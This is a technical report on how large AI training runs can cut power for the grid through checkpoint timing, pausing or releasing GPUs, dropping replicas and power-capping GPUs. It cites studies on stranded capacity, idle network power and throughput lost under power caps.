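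Developers use the formula. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) rederives it for Ling-1T, a trillion-parameter model whose run saved a checkpoint every 48 minutes. The formula may need correction on the largest clusters. *SPARe* (2026), which deals with more than 100,000 GPUs, uses a different optimum where restarts take more time than repeated work.

### Cuts that come on schedule

Aupy and colleagues show that the half interval in the formula holds for any pattern of failures, provided that the failures occur independently of the save times. A utility's request to cut power doesn't meet this condition, because the operator knows when the cut will begin and can save just before it. The run then repeats no work, whether its regular saves are five minutes or two hours apart.

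Lablup recorded 23 abnormal terminations, including both operator stops and unexpected failures. Runs that operators ended shortly after a checkpoint lost three to six minutes of work, while runs that failed unexpectedly late in the interval between checkpoints lost two to three hours.

When a job must end at a fixed time, it loses everything it does after its last save, as Benoit, Barbut and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fixed-work vs fixed-time checkpointing*. If every write took the same time $C$ and nothing failed, the job should start the last one exactly $C$ before the end. Real write times vary, so the operator has to choose between starting early and risking an incomplete save. In a large run, starting two minutes early wastes at most two minutes of training, but missing the deadline loses everything since the previous save.

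Random failures before the deadline make the problem so much harder that Benoit and colleagues found no closed formula even for a single save. In their simulations, the Young-Daly interval did poorly when only a few saves fit before the end, and well when the available time was at least a dozen intervals. At Lablup's 45-minute interval, a dozen intervals take nine hours. A run that faces one three-hour cut a day has about 21 hours between cuts, so it can keep saving at the Young-Daly interval to protect against failures and add a save before each cut.

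### Faster copies, and what survives a power cut

Newer checkpoint methods reduce some of these costs, but several of them protect against broken machines and not against a site losing power.

Saving checkpoints to drives inside the servers shortens the write to one or two seconds, according to Micron (2026), which makes memory and drives. The data stay on the drive when the power is off, but a run that resumes on other servers can't reach them, so it also needs a copy on shared storage. Frequent saves also wear out drives. In the tests of *Anatomy of a Data Pipeline in Deep Learning Training* (2026), training a model with only three billion parameters wrote 18 to 23 terabytes a day with a save every 100 steps, which is two to three times the manufacturer's daily rating for the drive.

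*FFTrainer* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) keeps copies in memory instead. It saves only the parts of the training state that exist on a single GPU, since every replica already has the weights. After each step, it sends these parts to a neighbouring server's memory when the training network is idle. If one server fails, the run repeats almost no work. In a test on 128 GPUs, recovery took 29 seconds, compared with 994 seconds for an existing system, and the copying slowed training by less than 3 percent.

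If a server and its neighbour fail together, both copies are lost. The authors consider this rare and add a conventional save only at long intervals, such as every 500 steps. A sudden power cut to the whole site erases every copy in memory. With six-second steps like Meta's, the run could then lose 50 minutes of work. Copies in memory therefore make $u$ small when single machines fail, but do not reduce it in an abrupt curtailment of the whole site.

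Newer software also shortens the delay when a run resumes on fewer GPUs. ByteDance's engineers used to convert a checkpoint to a new layout with a separate job, which took 31 minutes on average when a run resumed. Wan and colleagues' software converts it during loading. A 70-billion-parameter model that had run on 4,800 GPUs loaded onto 2,400 in 116 seconds, compared with 84 seconds in the original layout. Going from 2,400 to 4,800 took 401 seconds, mostly because of the records of each worker's place in the data.

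### Holding the GPUs or releasing them

A paused job can keep its GPUs and leave its state in their memory, which makes $C$, $S$ and $R$ unnecessary. *Checkpoint-Aware Coordination of LLM Training Loads for Power Grid Flexibility* (Cheng and Nguyen, 2026) compares this kind of pause with a full shutdown in a model that plans training and power generation together.

The model divides the day into 15-minute slots and tracks each job's executed progress, $x$, and saved progress, $q$. Training raises $x$, and a completed checkpoint write sets $q=x$. The difference $x-q$ is the work at risk, which the model limits to two hours of training. In each slot a job can train, write, hold or, if it has released its GPUs, wait. A job can release its GPUs cleanly only when $x=q$. If it stops abruptly, $x$ falls back to $q$ and the job must repeat the lost work.

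In the model, a GPU accounts for 1.11 kilowatts during training, 0.33 while a paused job holds it and 0.25 once the job releases it, excluding cooling and other overheads. Holding the GPUs cuts power by 70 percent, and releasing them cuts it by 77 percent. The bigger advantage of releasing them is that another job can use them in the meantime. But the paused job then has to reload its checkpoint when it resumes, which takes 15 minutes, or 30 for the largest jobs, and draws more power than holding.

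Reloading can also cause congestion. If several jobs resume together, their restores compete with each other and with other jobs' writes for the site's storage bandwidth, which the model sets at 200 gigabytes per second. The jobs' combined power draw can also exceed what a power line can carry, so a pause helps the grid only if the grid can supply the jobs when they resume.

The main tests use a standard 73-bus network, a simplified power system in which a bus is a point where lines, generators and customers connect. The network has 8.1 gigawatts of thermal generation, and the tests add three AI campuses with nominal peaks of 150, 300 and 500 megawatts. The campuses run 75 jobs in total. In the baseline, jobs start on arrival and save after every two hours of training. The coordinator may change this schedule by moving work, saves and releases, as long as each job meets its deadline and each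 campus is compensated for any extra cost.

In all 40 cases where the coordinator knew demand and renewable output in advance, it lowered total cost, counting both generation and compensation. The cases cover four kinds of day:

| | Sunny | Windy | Average | Peak demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median saving, every save time chosen freely | $13,120 | $11,890 | $2,400 | $1,200 |
| Share kept if jobs save every two hours of training | 94% | 92% | 85% | 79% |
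| Share kept if jobs also never release their GPUs | 74% | 70% | 63% | 23% |

Most of the benefit comes from moving training to better hours and releasing GPUs, and the exact timing of checkpoints adds little. When the coordinator chose the time of only each job's first checkpoint and spaced the rest two hours of training apart, it kept at least 90.37 percent of the best possible saving in every case. Exact timing matters even less when checkpoints are fast. With the 0.59-second stall that ByteDance measured, choosing the time of every checkpoint instead of only the first saved at most $11 more on the sunny day.

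Ignoring power line limits was riskier. In one peak-day case, a plan made without them could not run on the actual network because one line would have needed 6.4 megawatts more capacity.

The savings are small for campuses of this size. Over a year of simulated days, they came to $1.55 million, or 0.27 percent of the cost of running the generators. The main tests also leave out the cost of GPU time. At 25 cents per GPU-hour, holding 10,000 GPUs for three hours would cost $7,500, more than half the median saving on the sunny day. Across 19 cases, a charge at that level halved the savings.

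The coordinator did worse when it had to plan a day ahead from forecasts. On the tested peak day, its schedule cost $16,570 more than the baseline, whereas a schedule made with perfect knowledge would have saved $700. On the sunny day, planning from forecasts saved $10,240, but checkpointing every two hours saved more, $13,770. The peak-day result comes from a single day, though grid operators are most likely to ask for cuts when demand is high.

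### What the model assumes

Cheng and Nguyen treat the GPUs at a campus as interchangeable, so in their model a job that releases its GPUs can resume on any others at the same speed. In a cluster like Meta's, where traffic between pods is slower than within them, the speed would depend on which GPUs the job was given when it resumed.

The schedules use restart times fixed in advance and are sensitive to them. Adding 15 minutes to each of 25 restores caused 20 jobs to miss their deadlines. Allowing for the longer restores from the start avoided this but cost about $1,500 more. Fifteen minutes seems low compared with the 33 minutes Lablup measured on 480 GPUs, although that figure includes loading the training data.

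Competition for storage hardly mattered in the main tests. Average traffic over a slot could not exceed 67 gigabytes per second, and the limit was 200. Shorter bursts could go well above the limit, but spreading them out took less than four minutes.

The jobs are short, between 2 and 16 hours, and the model contains no random failures. A run that lasts for months has no same-day deadline, so it could accept longer pauses, but each pause would delay the developer's release. *Investigating Power Consumption Flexibility of AI Data Centers for Demand Response Participation* (Acun, Hankendi and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that jobs cannot be interrupted, so training sites in its simulation follow the grid's signal mainly with power caps. This result follows from that assumption and is not evidence that stopping works badly.

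Each job in the 73-bus tests trains on all of its GPUs or on none, so a campus can shed part of its load only by pausing some jobs while others continue. A campus with one large run cannot shed part of its load this way.

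## Simulation and power budgets: what a partial cut leaves stranded

To cut power, a campus with one large run has to take machines out of the run itself, which strands other equipment. Healthy GPUs sit idle when their group lacks a member, and switches and optical links stay on while the GPUs they serve are off. This stranded capacity is working equipment that the company has paid for, and may still be powering, but that cannot help the run.

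### The odds that a group is complete

A tensor group works only if all its members do. If a share $f$ of the GPUs is out of service at random, a group of $n$ GPUs is complete with probability

$$(1-f)^n.$$

| GPUs that must all work | 0.1% of GPUs out | 0.4% of GPUs out |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.2% | 96.8% |
| 32 | 96.8% | 88.0% |
| 64 | 93.8% | 77.4% |
| 256 | 77.4% | 35.8% |

If 0.1 percent of the GPUs in a 32,768-GPU cluster fail, 33 GPUs are lost. With tensor groups of 64, those failures break about 32 of the 512 groups on average, which takes some 2,000 GPUs out of the run. Each failure removes about sixty GPUs, compared with about eight if the groups had eight GPUs each.

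Arfeen and colleagues simulated a cluster of this size and also found that 94 percent remained available. Their abstract reports a larger loss, nearly 10 percent of training throughput. Broken tensor groups can't account for all of that loss, because 33 failed GPUs can break at most 33 groups, or 6.4 percent of the cluster. The larger figure probably includes healthy groups that stop because another stage of their replica is missing.

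Developers still use large groups because models train faster on them. In the same paper's test of a 480-billion-parameter model on 32,000 GPUs, each GPU reached 87 percent of the reference speed with NVLink domains of 32 GPUs, but only 68 percent with domains of eight.

Arfeen and colleagues simulated 15 days of failures at the rate Meta reported for Llama 3, assuming that a hardware repair takes three to five days and a software fix three hours. In the simulation, more than 0.1 percent of the GPUs were out 81 percent of the time. A run with groups of 64 would need about 2,500 spare GPUs to keep the batch at full size throughout, and those spares would sit idle most of the time.

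If a tensor group needs only 64 of the GPUs in a 72-GPU domain, the other eight can serve as spares, so a single failure no longer breaks the group. But this permanently sets aside 11 percent of all GPUs to avoid an average loss of about 6 percent.

### Running a damaged group with fewer GPUs

Arfeen and colleagues propose nonuniform tensor parallelism, which lets a tensor group keep running after some of its GPUs fail. Any GPU can handle any part of the sum that the group computes, as long as each column of the first matrix stays with the matching row of the second. If two GPUs in a group of 32 fail, the software can divide the same matrices into 30 slices, which gives each remaining GPU about 7 percent more work.

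Some parts of a layer divide less evenly. Attention, which relates the tokens in a text to each other, consists of separate units called heads. The simulated model has 128 heads, so 32 GPUs handle four each, but with 30 GPUs some must handle five.

The uneven slices also complicate the gradient exchange between replicas. If a matrix has 12,000 columns, each of the 32 GPUs in a healthy group holds the gradients for 375 columns, while each of the 30 in the damaged group holds 400. Direct exchange would require many small, unequal messages, with some GPUs sending 375 columns to one partner and 25 to another. The software therefore regroups each healthy group's gradients onto 30 of its GPUs, using the fast NVLink connections. Those 30 GPUs exchange gradients one to one with the 30 in the damaged group, and the software then spreads the result over all 32 GPUs in the healthy group. Most of this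 regrouping overlaps with the backward calculation. On a prototype of two eight-GPU servers, the method slowed a whole training step by less than 1 percent in the case the paper analyses in detail.

The damaged replica would still delay the others. One solution is to have it process less text per step. In the simulation, a replica with groups of 30 GPUs keeps pace if it processes seven sequences per step instead of eight, and one with groups of 28 keeps pace if it processes six. Another solution is to give its GPUs more power to raise their clock speed. Groups of 30 can then process all eight sequences at 15 percent above normal power per GPU, and groups of 28 can do so at 30 percent above. This requires racks with stronger power supplies and cooling.

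The main simulation uses domains of 32 GPUs, with eight domains to a replica:

| Method | Largest loss of throughput | Spare domains needed to keep the batch at full size |
|---|---|---|
| Drop what has failed | 12% | 90 |
| Smaller groups, less text | 3% | 16 |
| Smaller groups, more power | under 1% | 0 |

The simulated losses are for cases with up to 0.4 percent of GPUs out of service. At 0.4 percent, the formula above gives a 12 percent share of 32-GPU domains with at least one failed GPU, which matches the simulated loss from dropping those domains. The simulation therefore seems to assume that the job regroups its intact domains into complete replicas when it restarts. Without regrouping, a single failure would disable a whole replica of 256 GPUs, and 64 percent of replicas would be out of service.

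The method works less well if each failure removes several GPUs. Arfeen and colleagues note that in NVIDIA's GB200 racks it is often simpler to discard a whole server than to run it with a GPU missing. Discarding whole servers increased the loss in their tests, but dropping the domain was still much worse. Their simulator closely matched real runs on 8 to 512 GPUs, but the results for 32,000 GPUs are a large extrapolation.

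Giving the remaining GPUs extra power makes little sense during a power cut, because the damaged group then uses more power than it did when it was complete. Thirty GPUs at 115 percent power draw as much as 34.5 normal ones, and 28 at 130 percent draw as much as 36.4. After a few random failures, the increase is small for the whole cluster. But an operator who switches off GPUs to save power would end up using more, so only the version that processes less text is useful for curtailment.

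### Choosing which GPUs to switch off

These odds apply when GPUs fail at random. If a quarter of them did, a given group of 64 would have about a one in 100 million chance of staying complete, and the run would stop. An operator who plans to switch off a quarter of the GPUs can choose 128 of the 512 groups and leave the other 384 complete. If the operator also chooses whole replicas, the cut strands no healthy GPUs.

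The smallest cut of this kind is one replica, which in the simulated cluster is 256 GPUs, or less than 1 percent of the total. But Salpekar and colleagues settled on only 10 to 20 replicas for a run on about 100,000 GPUs, because each replica must hold the entire training state in its memory. The operator of such a run can shed load only in steps of 5 to 10 percent.

The operator also can't always choose which machines turn off. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga et al., 2026) describes a 150-megawatt Meta site with 83,000 GB200 GPUs. Meta's scheduler places jobs by network topology alone, while the power lines and switchboards form a separate tree. A replica whose machines are close together on the network may therefore draw power through several switchboards, and one switchboard may supply parts of several replicas.

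The site has five buildings with four halls each, and each hall has three main switchboards, for a total of 60. Each switchboard supplies about 1,400 GPUs, which Meta installs in pods of 72, so losing one switchboard would cut power to about 19 pods. If a run used the whole site and had 16 replicas, each replica would span 72 pods. The loss would then strand at least 53 healthy pods, or 125 if the 19 lost pods belonged to two replicas. Meta prefers to handle an overloaded switchboard by capping the power of the GPUs it supplies.

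Another option is to switch off a few GPUs in every domain. If every group shrinks from 32 GPUs to 28, the groups still match, so the gradients need no regrouping. This sheds an eighth of the GPUs without breaking any replicas, provided the model still fits in the remaining GPUs' memory. But every domain stays in use, so none of the domains' switches can be turned off.

### Power for switches with nothing to do

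Each of Meta's pods consists of two racks with 36 GPUs each, joined into one NVLink domain. Ardestani and colleagues report a power budget of 9.4 kilowatts per rack, or 18.8 per pod, for the NVLink switches inside the racks. The back-end network, a three-layer scale-out fabric that connects the pods, accounts for another 11.1 kilowatts per pod, or 8 to 9 percent of the site's 150 megawatts.

Suppose an operator stops half of the site's roughly 1,150 pods but keeps them ready, with every switch on. The table shows how much power the switches for those 576 pods would use.

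| Switches | Kilowatts per pod | Megawatts for half the pods | What must be off before the switch can be |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink | 18.8 | 10.8 | the pod |
| Fabric, first layer | 5.6 | 3.2 | the pod |
| Fabric, second layer | 0.9 | 0.5 | every pod it connects |
| Fabric, third layer | 4.5 | 2.6 | every part of the site it connects |

The total is about 17 megawatts, more than a tenth of the site's power. This is an upper bound for the switches because Meta's figures are planning budgets, not measurements.

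The servers' network cards could add about two megawatts for half the site. Meta doesn't disclose their power budget, but each GPU has two 400-gigabit cards of a type that NVIDIA's data sheet lists at 25 watts.

Meta's NVLink power budget may be too high. It works out at 261 watts per GPU, while *InfiniteHBD* (2025), a proposal for a cheaper type of domain, estimates 76 watts per GPU for the NVLink network of a standard 72-GPU rack. Part of the difference comes from the number of switch chips, since Meta's two-rack pod has 36 and NVIDIA's single rack has 18. The rest comes from the power assumed for each chip, which is 580 watts in Meta's budget and about 300 in the other estimate. At about 300 watts per chip, the total for half the site falls from 17 to about 13 megawatts.

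Switches use almost as much power when idle as when busy. On ARCHER2, a British supercomputer, each of the 768 switches drew 200 to 250 watts whatever the load, whereas an idle server drew about half as much as a busy one (Jackson, Simpson and Turner, 2023, *Emissions and energy efficiency on large-scale high performance computing facilities*). ARCHER2 uses CPUs and a different network from Meta's, so its wattages don't apply to Meta's equipment, but other studies find the same pattern. *It Is Time to Address Network Power Proportionality* (Röllin, Jacob and Vanbever, 2025) cites estimates that network equipment uses only 5 to 20 percent less power when idle than at its maximum. By those estimates, the network in Meta's budget would still draw 14 to 16 of its 17 megawatts when idle.

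The idle GPUs use power too. *The Model Parking Tax* (2026) measured an idle H100 at about 71 watts with no program loaded and 121 watts with one ready to run. At those rates, the 41,500 GPUs in half of Meta's site would draw three to five megawatts, though they are GB200s, which are larger chips and may draw more.

These loads limit how much power the cut saves. In Meta's budget, the GPUs and their memory use 69 kilowatts per pod, so idling them in half the pods saves at most 40 megawatts, or about 36 after subtracting their idle draw. That is only about a quarter of the site's power. Switching those pods off entirely, along with their NVLink and first-layer switches, raises the saving to about 60 megawatts, or 40 percent. The second and third switch layers still use about three megawatts for the pods that are off.

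### Why the upper layers stay on

The NVLink switches can shut down only with the whole domain because each GPU uses all of them. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) describes the standard 72-GPU rack, in which every GPU has 18 NVLink ports, one to each of the 18 switch chips. If 36 GPUs shut down, every chip still has 36 connections in use. Turning off half the chips would halve the remaining GPUs' NVLink bandwidth.

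The upper layers of the fabric have a similar problem on a larger scale. Suppose four racks each have one link to each of four upper switches. If two racks go off, each switch loses half its traffic, so two switches could in principle carry the rest. But each remaining rack has only one link to each switch, so turning off two switches would leave it with half its links. A run that depends on the fabric for its gradient exchange would slow down unless it had bandwidth to spare.

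Leaving half of a switch's ports unused saves little power. *Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching For Scalable LLM Inference Decode* (2026) notes that the power of a switch chip's core does not scale down with unused ports. Turning off individual ports may not help much either. Röllin and colleagues report that a port turned off in software can remain powered in hardware. They examined routers from major manufacturers and found no direct way for a user to power off unused components. An Ethernet standard from around 2010 lets idle links enter a low-power mode, but it became less appealing as links became faster and optical.

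Röllin and colleagues see these port problems as software faults that manufacturers could fix. They also propose adding optical circuit switches, which redirect light from one fibre to another without processing the data. In the example with four racks, such a switch could move all the links of the two remaining racks to two of the upper switches, so the operator could turn off the other two. Existing devices can do this in a few tens of milliseconds, fast enough for a training job that needs rearranging only when it starts or changes size. Powering an upper switch back up takes longer, so the operator would have to keep some on standby or accept a slower return to full size. Designers would also have to decide where to put the optical switches, since one in front of every ordinary switch would add a lot of equipment.

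### The network's share of power and cost

Röllin and colleagues estimate that the network uses 12 percent of the power in a cluster of 15,000 H100 GPUs, compared with the 8 to 9 percent that Meta budgets for its fabric. Neither figure includes NVLink. Most of the gap may come from the type of GPU, because Röllin and colleagues model a 400-watt version of the H100. With the 700-watt version that Meta used for Llama 3, the same network would use about 8 percent. Meta budgets 6 percent for the network in H100 clusters.

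The fabric's share of data-centre power has stayed small, even though the network itself is much faster, because AI servers have become more power-hungry. *Energy-Proportional Data Center Network Architecture Through OS, Switch and Laser Co-design* (2021) had projected that the share would grow, with optical transceivers alone accounting for 20 percent of data-centre power as servers became more efficient. With NVLink switches included, however, the network of Meta's GB200 site comes to about 34 megawatts, or 23 percent of the site's power.

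Public figures allow only a rough estimate of networking's share of a data centre's cost. *InfiniteHBD* puts the NVLink network of a 72-GPU rack at $9,563 per GPU, or about $690,000 per rack. Gherghescu (2024) prices such a rack at $3 million, which would make NVLink about 23 percent of it. If compute equipment takes 70 percent of a data centre's budget, as Gherghescu assumes, NVLink accounts for about 16 percent of the total, excluding the network between racks. The true share could differ by several percentage points, because the two sources priced the equipment independently and a component's cost isn't directly comparable with the selling price of a complete rack.

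A curtailed rack costs its owner far more in idle equipment than it saves in electricity. Spread evenly over five years, the rack's $3 million price comes to $68 an hour. The rack uses $17 of electricity an hour at its maximum of 130 kilowatts and an average US commercial price of 13 cents per kilowatt-hour. Even turning off the whole rack saves only a quarter of the cost of leaving it unused. The operator therefore has a strong reason to find other work for any machines that don't have to be off.

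### Other work for the leftover machines

When the aim is to save power, running other jobs on the idle GPUs uses up the saving, so it makes sense only where the cut has stranded more GPUs than necessary. If a site must shed 10 percent and its run can drop only whole replicas of 6.25 percent each, it has to drop two, or 12.5 percent. Some of the GPUs in the second replica can then take on other jobs without breaking the limit. The 53 pods stranded by the loss of one switchboard could all take on other jobs, because their own power supply is intact.

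Whether those GPUs suit another large job depends on where they are. Salpekar and colleagues place each replica within one zone of the network or one building, so removing a whole replica frees a compact block of GPUs that can train another model at nearly full speed. GPUs scattered across several zones are less useful. In that cluster, a message to another zone takes 15 times as long as one within a rack, and the links between zones have only about 36 percent of the capacity needed for all GPUs to send at full speed.

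A new job on the leftover GPUs can also slow the main run, because the two share a network. *The Cost of Synchronization in GPU Scale-Up Domains* (2026) explains that bandwidth and latency are uniform inside a domain but vary between domains with the path and competing traffic. If the new job delays even one of the main run's gradient exchanges, all the replicas wait. A job that stays within one domain avoids this problem, except when it reads or writes data.

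Small groups of idle GPUs rarely combine into a useful large one. In nonuniform tensor parallelism, all the domains of a damaged replica run at the size of the most damaged one, so that no pipeline stage holds up the others. If one 32-GPU domain in an eight-domain replica loses two GPUs, the seven healthy domains each leave two idle. Those 14 GPUs could work together only over the slower fabric between domains, so they are best used as seven pairs, for jobs that need at most two GPUs. Arfeen and colleagues offer them to lower-priority jobs until the repair is done. Their software also limits the number of idle GPUs by packing damaged domains into as few replicas as possible whenever the job restarts.

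## Controlled experiments: slowing every GPU instead of stopping some

A power cap keeps every GPU in the run, so none sit idle, but it slows training. Researchers can measure the slowdown directly by running the same job several times and changing only the cap, though they have mostly done so on a few dozen GPUs or fewer.

### How a power cap works

A capped GPU stays within its limit by lowering the clock of its compute cores. The chip's power consists of a static part, which it uses whenever it is on, and a dynamic part, which depends on the work:

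$$P = P_{\text{static}} + c\,V^2 f.$$

Here $f$ is the clock frequency, $V$ is the voltage and $c$ reflects how busy the chip is. A slower clock can run at a lower voltage, so dynamic power falls roughly with the cube of the frequency. *Kareus* (Wu, Chung and Chowdhury, 2026) measured a small training job on 16 A100 GPUs and attributed a fifth of its energy to static power. With that share and an exact cube law, a 30 percent power cut would reduce the clock speed by only 14 percent. In real training jobs the clock usually slows more than that, probably because the voltage can't keep falling with it.

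The power cap does not slow the memory. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues, 2026) tested H100 and H200 GPUs at caps from 200 to 700 watts and found the same memory clock at every setting. An H100 still read and wrote its memory at full speed under a 200-watt cap, so work that mostly moves data slows little.

Matrix multiplication depends more on the compute clock. In the same tests, it ran about 10 percent faster with each 100-watt step from 500 to 700 watts. Capping a GPU at 500 watts instead of 700 thus cuts its power by 29 percent and its speed by about 17 percent. Below 400 watts, each step down reduces speed much more.

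The lowest caps can also be unreliable. The H200's faster memory needs more power, which leaves less for computing. In a memory-heavy test with a 200-watt cap, its compute clock dropped from a maximum of 1,980 megahertz to 345, but the GPU still drew about 250 watts. An operator who had promised a reduction based on the 200-watt cap would have fallen short.

### Why the trained model stays the same

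Lowering the clock speed makes each multiplication take longer but doesn't change its result, so the batch, gradients and weight updates stay the same. The learning rate normally follows the number of steps or tokens, so it stays on schedule even though the run takes longer. A uniform cap slows all pipeline stages by about the same factor, so no stage waits much longer than before for its neighbours.

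Wu and colleagues note that a lower clock leaves communication bandwidth largely unchanged, so exchanges between GPUs slow down less than computation does. A run that spends much of each step waiting for data from other GPUs should therefore lose less speed under a cap than one that computes almost all the time.

### Speed lost for power saved

The largest set of measurements comes from Emerald AI, a company that sells software for adjusting data centres' power use. Colangelo, Dawson and colleagues (2026) report 131 runs on H200 GPUs, which are rated at 700 watts, in *Characterizing Job Power Elasticity for Power-Flexible AI Training*. They tested 25 jobs on 8, 16 or 32 GPUs. For each job, they kept the model, batch and software settings fixed and changed only the power cap, between 200 and 700 watts.

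They summarise each job with a Power Flexibility Index, the share of power saved divided by the share of throughput lost. If a job draws power $P$ and processes $T$ tokens per second under a cap, and $P_{\max}$ and $T_{\max}$ are the values without one, the ratio at that cap is

$$\frac{1-P/P_{\max}}{1-T/T_{\max}}.$$

The index averages this ratio over all the caps tested. A value above 1 means that, on average, the job's speed falls by a smaller percentage than its power use does. All 25 jobs scored above 1.

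The jobs included pre-training and fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model. Some models were dense, meaning that they use all their weights for every token. The others were mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their experts for each token.

| Jobs | Number | Range of the index | Median | Speed lost for a 30% power cut, at the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, pre-training and fine-tuning | 14 | 1.10–1.52 | 1.27 | 24% |
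| Mixture-of-experts pre-training | 7 | 1.24–1.57 | 1.43 | 21% |
| Mixture-of-experts fine-tuning | 4 | 1.79–2.67 | 2.10 | 14% |

For a dense model, a 30 percent cut therefore lowers throughput by $0.30/1.27$, or about 24 percent. If the cut lasts three hours, the run finishes about 43 minutes later.

Mixture-of-experts models tend to score higher because they spend more time on memory traffic, which a cap barely slows. The advantage is clear only for fine-tuning. Colangelo and colleagues had too few jobs to distinguish mixture-of-experts pre-training statistically from the dense group.

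A site with many jobs can use these differences by cutting flexible jobs more deeply than others. Colangelo and colleagues simulated this for mixes of 100 jobs. At a total cut of 30 percent, an allocation based on estimates of the index closed 63 percent of the throughput gap between an equal-share policy and the best possible one. A single large run can't do this because all its GPUs have to keep the same pace.

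### Deep cuts cost more than the average suggests

The index doesn't show how the loss grows as the cap gets tighter. Colangelo and colleagues also calculated it for the 8-GPU jobs without the 300- and 400-watt caps, and the difference between the two versions shows how the jobs did at those caps. The four dense jobs that trained Llama 3.1 70B had an average ratio of about 1 at those caps, so at roughly half power they lost about as much speed as they saved in power. A smaller dense model, Qwen3-32B, did somewhat better, at 1.1 to 1.3.

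At the dense median, capping GPUs to cut their power by 30 percent slows the run by 24 percent. Saving the same GPU power by removing replicas would mean taking out 30 percent of the GPUs, or about a third if the removed ones stayed on and drew idle power. The run would slow by about the same share and would usually have to restart. For a power cut of about half, capping loses most of its speed advantage, though it still avoids the restart. Removing whole servers also saves the power of their processors and fans.

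Larger jobs may also be less flexible. On the same four caps, pre-training Qwen3-32B scored 1.42 and 1.67 on 8 GPUs, 1.47 on 16, and between 1.23 and 1.30 on 32. The jobs also differed in batch size and sequence length, so this is weak evidence of a trend, but it is a reason not to assume that a run on 16,000 GPUs would do as well as the median.

Capping could slow a large run more than these measurements suggest. Each test lasted only 30 minutes, and the reported throughput is the average of the fastest tenth of the readings. Colangelo and colleagues chose this average to exclude pauses for checkpoints and evaluations, but it also excludes many ordinary slow steps. If tighter caps make slow steps more common, the reported figures understate the loss of throughput.

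The jobs also divided the work differently from a run like Meta's. They used sharded data parallelism, with expert parallelism in some mixture-of-experts jobs, but no tensor or pipeline parallelism. Tensor parallelism could reduce the loss, because a cap barely slows its frequent exchanges, or increase it, because each exchange waits for the slowest GPU in the group. These experiments can't show which effect is larger.

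Colangelo and colleagues repeated six jobs on H100s and got similar results, with no index changing by more than 0.16. But the H100 and H200 have nearly the same compute hardware, so the results are weak evidence about newer chips or those of other manufacturers.

### A smaller saving for the whole server

The study counts only GPU power, whereas a utility measures the whole site. In *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* (2025), Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues found that servers with eight H100 GPUs drew on average no more than about 7.8 kilowatts during training, or 76 percent of their rated 10.2 kilowatts. At 700 watts each, the eight GPUs account for at most 5.6 kilowatts of that.

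If the operator cuts the GPUs' power by 30 percent, the server's total power falls by about 1.7 kilowatts, or 22 percent. A dense job that slows by 24 percent as a result loses a slightly larger percentage of its speed than the server saves in power. The fans may slow down as the GPUs produce less heat, which would increase the saving a little. Cutting the server's power by 25 percent would require cutting GPU power by about 35 percent.

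For the same reason, a cap can reduce a server's power only so far. Even if all eight GPUs stayed within a 200-watt cap, they would still draw 1.6 kilowatts, and the rest of the server about 2.2. The total would be about half the server's normal training power, and the run would be very slow. To cut power further, the operator would have to stop the run or remove servers.

### Equal caps, unequal speeds

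GPUs of the same model can run at different speeds on the same power. Ujeniya and colleagues found one H200 whose memory drew about 10 percent more power than the others' at every cap, which left less for its compute cores. They also found that clock speeds in the matrix tests varied more at caps of 300 watts or below. A deep cap could therefore slow a synchronised run more than it slows the average GPU.

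Uneven cooling adds to the differences between GPUs. In *Characterizing the Efficiency of Distributed Training*, Go, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models on 32 H200 GPUs in servers where air flows from front to back. The rear GPUs, which receive air already warmed by the front ones, ran up to 27 percent hotter and lowered their clock speeds to avoid overheating. They became stragglers even though every GPU had the same specification.

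GPU clock speeds vary widely across a fleet. In *PRISM*, Golden, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) recorded average compute clocks from about 945 to 1,980 megahertz among 286,212 fully busy H100s. They estimated that a single GPU at 1,200 megahertz would raise a job's 95th-percentile step time by 7 to 18 percent, depending on the GPU's pipeline stage. When they deliberately slowed GPUs in real runs, the stages ranked in the same order by how much they lengthened steps.

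One alternative is to fix the clock speed instead of the power. This also saves some energy, because dynamic power rises so steeply with frequency. If a GPU spends half its time 10 percent above its average clock and half 10 percent below, the cube law gives

$$\frac{1.1^3+0.9^3}{2}=1.03,$$

or 3 percent more dynamic power than at a steady clock with the same average speed. In *The Cost of Synchronization in GPU Scale-Up Domains*, four A100s with the same fixed clock spent less time waiting for each other, but did not stop waiting altogether. The lowest clocks reduced the waiting most and slowed training by up to 14 percent. During a curtailment the run has to slow down anyway, so that cost matters less. But a fixed clock does not guarantee a fixed number of watts, and the operator has to check that the cut is deep enough.

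### Slowing the GPUs that would otherwise wait

Because the GPUs run at unequal speeds, the operator can also save a little power without losing throughput. Suppose seven GPUs finish their work in 0.95 seconds and then wait for an eighth, which takes a full second. If the operator slows the seven so that they also take a second, they use less power and the exchange still starts at the same moment.

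Kurzynski, Aga and Wu (2025), in *Lit Silicon*, tested this idea on servers with eight AMD MI300X GPUs. In their main test server, temperature differences made one GPU consistently slower than the rest. Their software compares when each GPU starts the same operation and gradually lowers the power caps of the GPUs that are ahead. Total GPU power fell by 4 percent while throughput stayed almost the same. The software took about 80 seconds to find suitable caps. Two tunings over three months saved 3.5 and 4 percent. The saving was smaller on a second server, where different GPUs were slowest at different times and fewer were consistently ahead.

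The same software can move power from the fast GPUs to the slow ones while keeping the total constant. This raised throughput by about 3 percent, which is useful during a curtailment, when the site has a fixed power budget. If a uniform cap had reduced a run to 76 percent of its normal speed, a 3 percent gain would bring it to about 78 percent. At the lowest cap tested, 500 watts, the gain was smaller and the results varied more. AMD employs one of the three authors and helped fund the work. No test used more than one server.

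Developers can also give the faster GPUs more work, but they cannot always divide the work finely enough. Go and colleagues assigned extra layers to the cooler GPUs. Efficiency improved by 4 percent for a model they could split into stages of 19 and 21 layers, but fell by 7 percent for one that needed stages of 11 and 13.

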